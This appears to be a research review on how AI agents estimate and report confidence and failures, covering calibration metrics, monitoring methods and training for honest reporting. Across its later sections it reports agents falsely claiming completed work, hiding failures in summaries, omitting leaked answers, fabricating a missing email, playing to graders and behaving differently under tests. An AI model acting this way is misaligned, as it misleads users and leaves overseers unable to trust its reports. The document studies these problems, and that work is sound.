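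*Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) found no gain in accuracy from letting a fact-checker answer "uncertain". The checker gave that answer for six of 95 claims, three of them true and three false, and was right on 97.8% of the rest. A search-based checker that always answered was right on 97.9% of all 95. Each made two mistakes, so abstaining left six claims undecided without reducing the number of errors. The test is too small to show that abstaining never helps.

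One remedy is a coverage target, which exposes a checker that abstains too often. The target should apply only to cases with adequate evidence, because a target for all cases could push the checker to guess when evidence is missing. A separate test can remove the evidence and confirm that the checker abstains. Ghosh ran both kinds of test. With independent evidence attached, the checker classified 76 of 78 honest claims as proven. After Ghosh removed the evidence from 60 honest messages, all 60 became unproven.

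Requiring a checker to give a reason for abstaining lets someone check whether the abstention was justified. If the checker reports that it had no access to the database, a developer can try the same connection. Similarly, Agent-as-a-Verifier may use a weaker kind of evidence only after recording why every stronger method on its list was unavailable, and a separate call to the model must approve the downgrade.

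Pending cases need a deadline and a person responsible for them. The airline could check the refund again after ten business days and pass it to a named employee if it is still pending. Missing the deadline wouldn't prove that the refund had failed, but the airline could then verify the narrower statement that it had not completed by 15 March. If nobody kept a record, waiting won't help, so the case should go straight to someone who can contact the payment service or the customer. If they can't settle it either, it should stay in the unresolved share, with the reason recorded.

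## How well agents state their own confidence

An agent that reports only "unverified" describes a refund that almost certainly went through the same way as one that probably didn't. It could tell the customer more by giving a probability, such as "I'm 90% sure the refund went through". No single outcome can prove that statement wrong, because 90% forecasts should fail one time in ten, so someone has to compare many of the agent's forecasts with what happened.

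### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it turns out to be right. Let *c* be the confidence and let *Y* be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Calibration requires

Pr(*Y* = 1 | *c* = *p*) = *p*

for every value *p* that the agent uses. Of all the refunds it reports with 90% confidence, 90% should exist. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group forecasts with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

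Discrimination is the tendency to give higher confidence to successes than to failures. Researchers usually measure it with the AUROC, which counts a success and a failure with equal confidence as half a correct ranking.

The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*c*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

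Suppose three agents each attempt ten refunds and complete six.

| Stated confidence | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 60% on every task | (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 90% on the six successes, 20% on the four failures | (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.022 | 0.14 | 1 |

The agent that always says 60% is perfectly calibrated, but with either that agent or the one that always says 90%, the user would have to check all ten refunds to find the four that are missing. The third agent is less well calibrated than the second but far more useful, because the user can go straight to the four failures.

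### Ways to obtain a confidence figure

| Method | Cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before the run | One prompt, perhaps with time to look through the files | The agent can't foresee what will go wrong |
| Ask during the run | A prompt at each checkpoint | Confidence can drift without tracking the outcome |
| Ask after the run | One prompt, or a full review of the work | Plausible-looking work can persuade the agent that it succeeded |
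| Compare repeated runs | Several complete runs | The runs can all make the same mistake |
| Use a separate verifier's score | Extra model calls, plus labelled runs to interpret the score | The verifier may overlook the same errors as the agent |
| Use the past success rate | Reliable records of similar tasks | Every task in the group gets the same figure |

Past success rates can be refined into predictions for a particular agent and task. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) uses features of coding agents and tasks to estimate each agent's ability and each task's difficulty, so it can predict success even on a task that no agent has tried. But a prediction made before a run can't reflect a timeout during it.

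### How overconfident agents are

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and May 2026. The agents worked on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and work with files. After each run, the agent saw its full conversation history and rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

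Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA, but every model was still severely overconfident on the airline tasks.

Discrimination improved less, and on GAIA it stagnated or got worse. On the airline tasks, newer models did somewhat better, but for most models, setting aside the least confident runs was no better than setting aside runs at random. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were modest exceptions. With any of the other models, an airline could not have relied on the model's confidence to decide which refunds to check.

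Errors in a benchmark can make agents look more overconfident than they are. If an agent completes a task correctly but the answer key is wrong, its justified confidence counts as overconfidence. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the original 50 airline tasks because they contained errors, and this clearly improved the measured calibration.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, compared different times and ways of asking agents to estimate the chance of success. Three models from late 2025 attempted 100 difficult coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A separate agent running on the same model made each estimate. It saw either the task alone or the finished patch, and in one version it had to look for bugs before answering. It could read the code but not change it. Each cell in the table gives the average prediction, followed by the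 AUROC.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Asked before the work | 70% / 0.62 | 99% / 0.53 | 64% / 0.64 |
| Asked after the work | 73% / 0.58 | 77% / 0.51 | 61% / 0.55 |
| Asked after looking for bugs | 61% / 0.55 | 62% / 0.57 | 47% / 0.64 |

Seeing the finished patch didn't help the models distinguish successes from failures, and may have made them slightly worse at it, though the differences are too small to be conclusive with only 100 tasks. In one case, the estimator gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the fix depended on an exact setting name that it couldn't look up. After seeing a tidy patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

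Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence but raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered confidence by about the same amount on good and bad patches, so it didn't help tell them apart. A simple statistical correction to the ordinary estimates would have calibrated them much better, with an expected calibration error of 0.01 instead of 0.30. For the other two models, confidence fell more on bad patches than on good ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

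None of these estimates did as well as a constant guess. The best Brier scores from any method were 0.31 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude. Using each model's actual success rate as the forecast for every task would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. A company wouldn't know those rates exactly in advance, but a rough figure from past work would probably still have beaten asking the model.

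### Confidence during the run

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each run. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% to 37% to 17%. It fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so a user who stopped a run because confidence was falling would often have stopped one that was going to succeed. Claude's ECE was lowest at the halfway point, but only because its average confidence was then close to the true success rate of 27%.

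Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the opposite trend in other Claude models. They asked ten models for a confidence estimate after every tool call on 499 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified. All ten were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The prompts may explain part of the disagreement, because Kaddour and colleagues told the model to consider signs of confusion. Either way, a rise or fall in confidence during a run is weak evidence about how the run will end.

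Barkan and colleagues tested whether overconfidence affects what models do. They offered models nine coding contracts in sequence, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. The models could solve half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly all of them and made almost no profit. After failing at some, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half, and its profits rose, although it barely improved at telling which tasks it could solve. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates of success, so their poor decisions came mainly from overestimating their chances.

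There is less evidence on computer-use agents. *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes confidence estimation for such agents as underexplored, and its method estimates confidence in single clicks, not whole tasks. Past success on a task also doesn't guarantee that an agent will succeed again, since desktop agents can fail tasks they have completed before, as Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*.

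Some researchers bypass the agent's stated confidence or try to improve it. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predicted success from the internal activity of three open-weight models working on Bash, SQL and Python tasks. This worked better than methods based on the models' output, but users of proprietary models usually can't see the internal activity it requires. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small agent on the outcomes of its own runs in a simulated household. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed as many tasks as before.

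### Agreement across repeated runs

An agent that does the same thing each time it runs a task may be more likely to be right. If the task is issuing a refund, the repeat runs need to happen in a copy of the system so that they don't pay the customer again.

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, ran five models on τ²-bench and a set of tool-use tasks. They tested three ways to predict whether a run had succeeded: its agreement with three repeat runs, the model's own assessment, and the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its actions. Agreement was often the best predictor, and self-assessment was usually the best of the methods that needed little extra compute, but no method was reliable for every model and task type. Word probabilities were especially erratic. For one model on the telecom tasks, their AUROC was 0.23 using only the first turn and 0.73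 using the average over all turns.

Comparing the tools used in each run, or having another model judge whether the runs reached the same outcome, usually worked better than the other measures of agreement. Closing messages are a poor basis for comparison because four runs can all end with "your refund has been processed" when none of them issued a refund.

Runs can also agree on a wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), an audit of 265,000 answers to science and mathematics questions, found that agreement was a weaker sign of correctness for the most consistent frontier model than for others. Different models can share mistakes too. Kaddour and colleagues asked their three models for pass-or-fail predictions on the coding tasks before the work began. All three made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

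Even an excellent confidence score doesn't fix a failed task. In *Consistency Is Not Correction*, Sethi (2026) measured how often a small model gave the same answer to reworded prompts, and had it try again when agreement was low. The score reached an AUROC of 0.99, but every task ended with the same result as a single attempt, despite using 4.32 times as many model calls. A person could still use such a score to decide which results to check.

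### E-valuator

A verifier that scores a run after every step could warn the user before the run ends. If it raises an alarm whenever the estimated chance of success drops below 10%, more than 10% of successful runs can trigger a false alarm, even with calibrated scores, because a long run gives the score many chances to dip.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, turn the running scores into a test that limits false alarms over the whole run. After step *t*, the test computes

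*M*ₜ = Pr(scores so far | the run will fail) / Pr(scores so far | the run will succeed)

A value of 4 means that the scores are four times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one. Nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, so the researchers train a simple classifier for each step on runs with known outcomes. If the classifier estimates the chance of success as *g*, and a share *π* of all runs succeed, Bayes' rule gives

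*M*ₜ = (1 − *g*)/*g* × *π*/(1 − *π*)

For example, if 80% of runs succeed and the classifier gives this one a 50% chance, *M*ₜ is 1 × 4 = 4.

The alarm threshold comes from a second set of labelled runs. For each successful run, the method records the highest value that *M*ₜ reached. It then sets the threshold high enough that, with probability at least 1 − *δ* over the choice of labelled runs, at most a share *α* of future successful runs will set off the alarm, however long they last.

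This guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor, though a poor classifier will catch fewer failures. It requires correct labels and future runs that resemble the labelled ones, so a new model or a change in refund policy could invalidate it. The method can raise an alarm only if the second set has at least log *δ* / log(1 − *α*) successful runs, which is 49 for *α* = 0.09 and *δ* = 0.01.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of mathematics problems and general or medical questions. These are the results for HotpotQA, a question-answering set, with a false alarm limit of 40%:

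| Method | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score | 84% | 60% |
| Raw score with a safe threshold | 36% | 12% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |

E-valuator caught nearly as many failures as the raw score did, with about half the false alarms. On a set of mathematics problems, stopping flagged runs early cut the text the model generated by 16%, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49% because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

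A customer can't tell from the guarantee how likely it is that an unflagged refund exists. Suppose 700 of 1,000 runs succeed and the HotpotQA rates apply. E-valuator would flag 234 failures and 217 successes, so nearly half the alarms would be false. Of the 549 unflagged runs, 66 (12%) would have failed. For refunds, missed failures may matter more than false alarms. The developer can use the same method to limit missed failures instead by swapping the roles of success and failure, but would then need enough labelled failures to set the threshold.

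### Confidence in the plan, the reply and the effect

An agent that says "I'm 90% sure the refund went through" is combining several judgments into one number. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between gaps in a model's knowledge, unreliable tools, and errors that build up over a run. Each calls for a different response, and the user can't tell from a single number which one is needed.

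| Statement | What could make it wrong | What to do if confidence is low |
|---|---|---|
| "The fare rules allow this refund" | The agent misread the policy | Check the policy or ask a staff member |
| "The payment service accepted the request" | The tool's reply was false or incomplete | Read the refund's status again |
| "The money will reach your card" | The refund fails later | Check again after the expected delay |

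The agent may be nearly certain that the service accepted the request but unsure whether the customer was entitled to the refund. Another agent may have the opposite doubt, and both might report 90% confidence overall. The agent can also estimate each figure differently. For example, it could use the airline's records of past refunds to estimate the chance that the money arrives.

Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step doesn't generally give the chance that every step succeeded. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that each succeed half the time. The product is 25%, but the true chance is 50% if the steps always succeed or fail together, and zero if one succeeds only when the other fails. The same problem arises with a refund, where one wrong booking number could make every step go wrong. To combine the figures correctly, the agent would have to estimate the chance that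 each step succeeded given that the earlier ones did.

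## Testing and training models to report failures

Developers can check an agent's reports and can also train the model to write more accurate ones. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or a judge scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A model will learn to admit failures this way only if admitting them raises its score.

### What the reward leaves out

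*EnvOpt* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which honesty made no difference to the score. An agent based on GPT-6 Astra had built simulated environments for training a small open-weight model, each with its own verifier. One task required the model to deliver audio clips by an approved route and report the delivery status accurately. In two attempts, the model tried to send the clips to a download tray before it had permission, and the tool rejected the call. The model apologized for the error in one attempt, but in the other it told the user that it had "prepared and delivered the bundle". In both attempts, it later got permission, delivered the clips and received full reward, because the verifier checked only the final state, not the messages.

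The effect of this on training depends on how the other attempts went. Huang and colleagues used GRPO, a training method that compares attempts at the same task, here in groups of eight. If attempt *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In the audio task, every recorded attempt got full reward, so each had an advantage of zero and the model learned nothing from them. Suppose instead that four of the eight attempts succeed and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1. If one of the successes contains the false delivery claim, training makes that claim more likely along with the actions that earned the reward.

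Failed tasks have the same problem. In another environment, the agent had to publish exactly one post with the right contents. Huang and colleagues tested the verifier with an attempt that published the wrong text and then reported, "It is done." That attempt correctly earned 0, but an attempt that published the wrong text and admitted it would also earn 0.

Advani found that confident closing language sways some judges, so a false claim may sometimes earn the reward meant for a real success. The table shows how three scoring rules would treat the $686 refund if a completed task earns 1 point and an accurate report earns a further *h* points under the third rule.

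| | State check only | Judge that believes the report | State check plus report check |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success | 1 | 1 | 1 + *h* |
| Success reported as failure | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Honest failure | 0 | 0 | *h* |
| False success | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Rewarding honest reports of failure doesn't necessarily encourage the agent to give up. Suppose it gets 1 point for completing the refund and *h* points for reporting the outcome accurately. If it has a chance *p* of completing the refund, trying and then reporting accurately scores *p* + *h* on average, while stopping at once and admitting it scores only *h*. Giving up scores higher only if the agent also loses more than *p* points for the effort of trying, such as taking extra steps.

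The report check will make mistakes. If it flags a share *a* of accurate reports and misses a share *m* of false ones, an accurate report earns (1 − *a*)*h* on average and a false one earns *mh*. FaithDetector, the claim checker built by Yang and colleagues, flagged about 2% of faithful claims and missed about 13% of unfaithful ones. At those rates, a report with a single claim would earn about 0.98*h* if it were true and 0.13*h* if it were false. That gap would probably shrink during training, because the model would be rewarded for making the kinds of false claims the checker misses.

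There is some evidence that models learn to please whoever grades them. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model. Some of the coding environments used to train it based part of the reward on a grader model's judgment of its behavior. According to the system card (a developer's published account of its tests on a new model), researchers found signs in the model's internal activity that it was taking the grader into account in those environments, and these signs grew during training.

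When they suppressed that internal activity, the model was less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, draw attention to its own good conduct, or say that it had followed the user's instructions, and its reward fell. Suppression mainly affected how the model presented its work, and the researchers saw few signs of grader awareness in real use. Still, phrases like "I want to flag one judgment call" may partly be a habit that graders rewarded, so they aren't good evidence that the rest of a report is complete.

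### Anthropic's test of code summaries

The same system card describes a direct test of whether a model reports failures. It works as follows.

1. The researchers take transcripts of coding work from earlier training runs. Each contains clear signs of failure, such as failing tests, a requested feature that the agent never built, or a design decision made without the user's approval.
2. They select transcripts in which the model being trained at the time went on to mislead the user in its final summary.
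3. They place a transcript in the tested model's context, as if that model had done the work.
4. They add a message asking for a summary, so that the model doesn't simply go back to work. The message requests either a status report or a description of a pull request. Some versions are neutral, and others begin, "Looks like you did a great job!"
5. They count the summary as dishonest if it doesn't tell the user about the failures.

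Earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries in more than half of the cases. Mythos 5 gave them slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.8 but much less often than every other Claude model in the comparison. *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a guide to the card by the software agency Digital Applied, gives the rates as 4.6% for Mythos 5 and 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Those percentages don't estimate how often either model misleads users in ordinary work, because every transcript contains a failure and the researchers chose transcripts that had already led one model to mislead. This makes the test hard, perhaps especially for models that resemble the one that wrote the original summaries. On the other hand, the transcripts are shorter than ones with similar failures in real use. Anthropic describes this test and related ones as relatively simple "toy" evaluations that are less predictive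 of long tasks, where Claude is most likely to misreport its work. It still expects the ranking of models to carry over to real use.

A model can also mention a problem without making clear that it is one. In another test, Anthropic asked models to analyze data with code that had a planted flaw. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 identified the flaw every time. In one case, a script treated missing ages as zero. Opus corrected the average, told the user this went slightly beyond the request and explained how to undo it. Mythos kept the zeros, called them a "convention", warned that they skewed the results and offered to change the code. Both disclosed the flaw, but a hurried reader would be more likely to act on Opus's message.

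### How instructions change disclosure

Anthropic also tested whether models admit to seeing answers they weren't supposed to see. Claude solved problems using read-only access to the company's internal systems, where the researchers had deliberately left permissions weak enough for answers to leak. They sometimes told Claude not to use particular tools that would expose the answers.

They looked only at runs where the model had seen leaked information, and asked four questions about each:

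- Did the model's explanation to the user mention the information?
- Did its final summary openly say that it had seen something it shouldn't have?
- Did its reasoning discuss hiding this?
- Did it admit this when asked directly?

When asked directly, models disclosed leaks in the vast majority of cases, but they did so much less often unasked. Without a system prompt asking them to report leaks, only Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 reported finding one on their own. Even with such a prompt, Mythos 5 didn't report the leak in about 25% of runs.

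When the system prompt described using leaked information as "cheating", every Claude model became less likely to mention using it in the final explanation. Anthropic concludes that models are less honest about actions labeled this way. An operator who forbids an action may therefore also discourage the agent from admitting to it.

In some of these cases, the model may have seen the leaked answer, learned that using it was cheating and solved the problem independently, so it had no use of the leak to report. The researchers selected runs in which the model had seen the information, which doesn't establish that the model used it. They found reasoning about concealment in only a few transcripts, and their examples were fairly harmless, such as a model working out how to "ignore" leaked data. Solving the problem independently wouldn't excuse the model in the 25% of runs where it omitted a leak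 that the prompt had asked it to report.

Instructions also affect how models handle impossible tasks. In a computer-use test, researchers asked models to do things like forward an email that didn't exist. The models should have reported the problem, but some wrote the missing email themselves and sent it. Prompts that discouraged such workarounds reduced them, though Mythos 5 used them slightly more often than Opus 4.8 under every system prompt in the test.

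Newer models can have a different fault, which is stopping too soon. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide to the model it released in November 2026, Fable 5.2 sometimes ends a long task early with a list of what remains, or stops at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. The guide suggests adding an instruction to be persistent and not to stop while work remains. That makes sense for a long coding job, but when a refund request has just timed out, stopping and accurately reporting what happened may be better than persisting. An airline that adds the instruction should therefore test how its agent then handles payments whose outcome is uncertain.

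### Confessions

OpenAI has tried rewarding honesty separately from the main answer. Its *How confessions can keep language models honest* (3 December 2025) presents this four-step training method as an early proof of concept.

1. The model answers the user, and the usual reward scores the answer on qualities such as correctness, style and helpfulness.
2. A system message asks the model for a second output, the confession. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest*, it lists the objectives and constraints that the answer should have met, analyzes whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls.
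3. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone.
4. The model keeps whatever reward its answer earned, even if the confession admits that the answer broke the rules. An honest admission increases the total reward.

The researchers expect this reward to be harder to game than the usual one. They explain on OpenAI's alignment blog that a reward combining many qualities can lead a model to write an answer that only looks good, because a good one may be hard to produce. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), they compare the confession to an "anonymous tip line", except that a model can turn itself in and still keep what it gained from misbehaving.

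That exception is a serious limitation for the airline customer. Suppose no refund exists, the judge scoring the main answer accepts whatever the agent writes as true, and each part can earn up to 1 point.

| Message to the customer | Confession | Reward for the answer | Reward for the confession |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your refund has been processed" | "I issued the refund" | 1 | 0 |
| "Your refund has been processed" | "I never issued the refund" | 1 | 1 |
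| "I couldn't issue your refund" | "I never issued the refund" | 0 | 1 |

The agent gets the most reward by misleading the customer and then confessing to the developer. A better judge of the main answer would remove the incentive to mislead. Without one, the airline has to read the confession before the message goes out and hold back any message that the confession contradicts.

According to Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm, OpenAI's main result was that the model misbehaved and didn't confess only 4.4% of the time across tests designed to provoke bad behavior. If this is a share of all cases, as the wording suggests, the share of misbehavior that the model didn't confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of the cases and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them.

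Someone also has to establish whether a confession is true. In a small replication, the blogger abhishuoza avoided this difficulty by choosing tasks with word-count instructions, which a program can check exactly. In its confession, the model graded how well its answer had met each objective and gave an overall mark from 1 to 7. A small language model scored the answer, and a fixed program scored the confession by comparing it with the facts. Each reward affected only the part of the output it was based on. To score a confession about a refund, a program would need access to the payment records. A reward model that read only the transcript might reward the agent for sincerely repeating a false "success" message from a faulty tool.

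A confession can include only information that the model has or can work out from its records. Asking a separate question sometimes helps, as it did with the leaked answers and with the final camera images in Bai and colleagues' robot tests. But the coding models that Kaddour and colleagues tested were badly overconfident about finished patches, and training them to be candid would not have helped them recognize that the patches were wrong.

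### Why laboratory rates are so much lower

A dishonesty rate of 4.6% is hard to reconcile with the outside studies. In OverclaimBench, for example, Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete file review in 36 of 100 runs. Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim in more than a third of the real coding reports they examined.

Neither the denominators nor the treatment of silence explains the difference between the first two figures. Anthropic's test counts only work that contains a failure, while the 36% is a share of all runs, including any in which Opus 5 read every file. Excluding those runs could only raise the 36%. Both tests count silence about a gap against the model.

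The type of failure probably matters more. In Anthropic's transcripts, a failing test or another clear sign of trouble appears before the model writes its summary. A skipped file leaves no error message, so the model has to compare the files it opened with the files it was given. Some errors in real coding sessions are similarly hard to notice, such as running a check on the wrong version of a service. Anthropic's test therefore mainly measures whether a model discloses an obvious failure, while the outside studies also measure whether it notices the failure.

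Failures are harder to notice in longer tasks because the evidence may be thousands of lines back. Anthropic's test also has the model describe what was done after the work has stopped, while an agent reviewing files is mainly trying to deliver the review and may treat how much it covered as a detail. The tested model didn't do the work it summarizes, and the effect of this is less clear. It may spot someone else's mistakes more easily, but the researchers chose transcripts likely to lead a model to excuse them.

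Yang and colleagues also held the real coding reports to a stricter standard by counting minor errors, while Anthropic's test is about undisclosed failures. Some studies also covered older models, which may add to the difference. The sessions that Tang and colleagues searched ended in April 2026, before Mythos 5 came out, and earlier Claude models did badly even on Anthropic's test.

Evidence from Anthropic's own staff suggests that the low test rate doesn't fully carry over to daily work. The same system card also examines how Mythos 5 behaved in internal use. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), which summarizes that section, describes 886 real sessions and six recurring kinds of failure. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. The 886 figure counts sessions rather than failures, so it can't be compared with the 4.6% test rate, but the sessions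 do show the same model misreporting its work outside the test.

Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. In Anthropic's audits of its newest models, researchers use interpretability tools to look for signs that a model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. It also notes that Anthropic's card gives little indication of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. The audits cover many kinds of behavior, so the 43% doesn't apply directly to code summaries.

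Other developers have the same problem. Transformer quotes the outside evaluator Apollo as saying that GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment, given how often it recognized tests. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to add that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

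Researchers could test some of these explanations by taking finished file reviews in which an agent had skipped files and adding Anthropic's request for a status report. If most models then admitted the gaps, the wording of the request would account for much of the difference, and operators could reduce misreporting by asking that question at the end of every run. If the models still claimed full coverage, they would more likely have failed to notice the gaps, and the harness would have to supply a list of unopened files.

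## How reported uncertainty changes trust and decisions

When an agent reports that a refund may have failed, the report helps the customer only if it changes what the customer does. The customer might check a card statement, ask a staff member, or do nothing. How people respond depends on how the agent words the uncertainty and whether they have a practical way to check.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

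*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) summarizes Lee and See's definition of trust, which comes from research on automation and is still widely used, as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve a goal under uncertainty. Reliance, by contrast, is a behavior, which here means acting on an agent's report without checking it. A customer may distrust an airline's agent but still have to rely on it, because only the airline can read the database. An accountant may trust a colleague completely and still check every payment over $500.

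*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference, which for an agent's reports means accepting the correct ones and checking the wrong ones. An airline customer who believes a false "refund processed" report has relied too much, while one who disbelieves a true one and disputes the charge has relied too little.

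A person who accepts every report from an agent that is right 95% of the time will usually be right, but will also accept every false report. Experimenters therefore need to measure acceptance rates separately for correct and incorrect reports. A warning that lowers both rates equally has made people more suspicious without making them better at spotting errors. In the review, attempts to improve appropriate reliance helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

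In 1983, Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and takes away the practice they need to step in when the machine fails. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) takes this irony as its starting point. Research since Bainbridge has found that people monitor reliable automation less closely, so users of an agent that rarely misreports may be badly prepared for the time it does.

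### When a check is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that a report is false, *L* the loss if nobody catches the error, and *C* the cost of checking. A check is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *C*

This assumes that the check finds the error in time to fix it. If it does so only with probability *d*, the condition becomes *d* × *p* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose an agent carries out 100 tasks and fails eight of them. Each failure the user misses costs $50 and each check costs $5, so checking a task saves money on average only if its chance of failure is above 10%. If the agent reports "done" every time, the user knows only that each task has an 8% chance of having failed. The user's best choice is then to check nothing and lose $400.

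Now suppose the agent reports that 80 tasks look sound and 20 are doubtful. Two of the 80 failed, as did six of the 20. The expected loss is $1.25 for each task that looks sound and $15 for each doubtful one, so the user should check only the doubtful ones.

| Reports | What the user checks | Cost of checks | Loss from missed failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Done" every time | Nothing | $0 | 8 × $50 = $400 | $400 |
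| "Done" every time | All 100 tasks | $500 | $0 | $500 |
| 20 doubtful tasks, with six of the failures | The 20 | $100 | 2 × $50 = $100 | $200 |
| 20 tasks flagged at random | The 20 | $100 | 6.4 × $50 = $320 | $420 |

The better reports save $200, even though the agent completes no more tasks than before and 14 of the 20 tasks it flags as doubtful turn out to be fine. The last row shows that 20 flags placed at random would cover 1.6 failures on average, and a user who checked the flagged tasks would end up slightly worse off than one who checked nothing.

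A $5 check on the $686 refund is worth making if the chance of a false report is above 0.7%, assuming the customer would otherwise lose the whole sum. Roughly 12% of success claims were false in the airline and retail runs that Advani studied. The real loss may be smaller, since a customer who notices the missing money a month later can still ask for it, but at that error rate the check is worth making unless the loss is below about $42.

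In a long task, the user also has to decide when to check the agent's work. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treated this as a scheduling problem. Confirming every step wastes the user's time, while confirming only at the end can mean redoing everything after an early mistake. Their model places checkpoints to minimize the total expected time, including the time to find an error, correct it and redo the later steps. They tested it with 48 people who monitored agents and repaired their mistakes. The intermediate checkpoints cut completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. The model minimizes time and assumes that users fix the errors they find, so it doesn't directly cover losses that go unnoticed, such as a missing refund.

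### Experiments with uncertain answers

Most experiments on expressed uncertainty concern answers to questions. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment with language models, compared confident answers with hedged ones. Later papers agree that the hedge in its title made people rely on the model less, but they describe the benefit differently. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) says that the hedge reduced reliance when the model was wrong, and that "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes a general drop in acceptance with no gain in accuracy. The difference matters because appropriate reliance requires a selective drop, when the model is wrong.

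Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether it matters which part of an answer an uncertainty estimate applies to. They gave 192 people who didn't work in medicine eight difficult medical questions with answers from a language model. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or search the web before deciding. They were divided into four groups of 48. The control group saw no uncertainty, the second group saw one percentage for the whole answer, and the third saw each word shaded according to the model's uncertainty when generating it. The fourth saw what the researchers call relation-level uncertainty, a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.

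| | No uncertainty | Whole answer | Diagram of arguments | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Opened a link | 56% | No significant change | 32% | No significant change |
| Searched the web | 34% | No significant change | 25% | No significant change |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Answered correctly | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

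The word shading made people more likely to agree with the model (odds ratio 1.62). The diagram made people less likely to check outside sources by opening links (odds ratio 0.42) or searching (0.81), and it lowered their confidence in their own answers by 0.40 standard deviations. None of the formats significantly changed accuracy.

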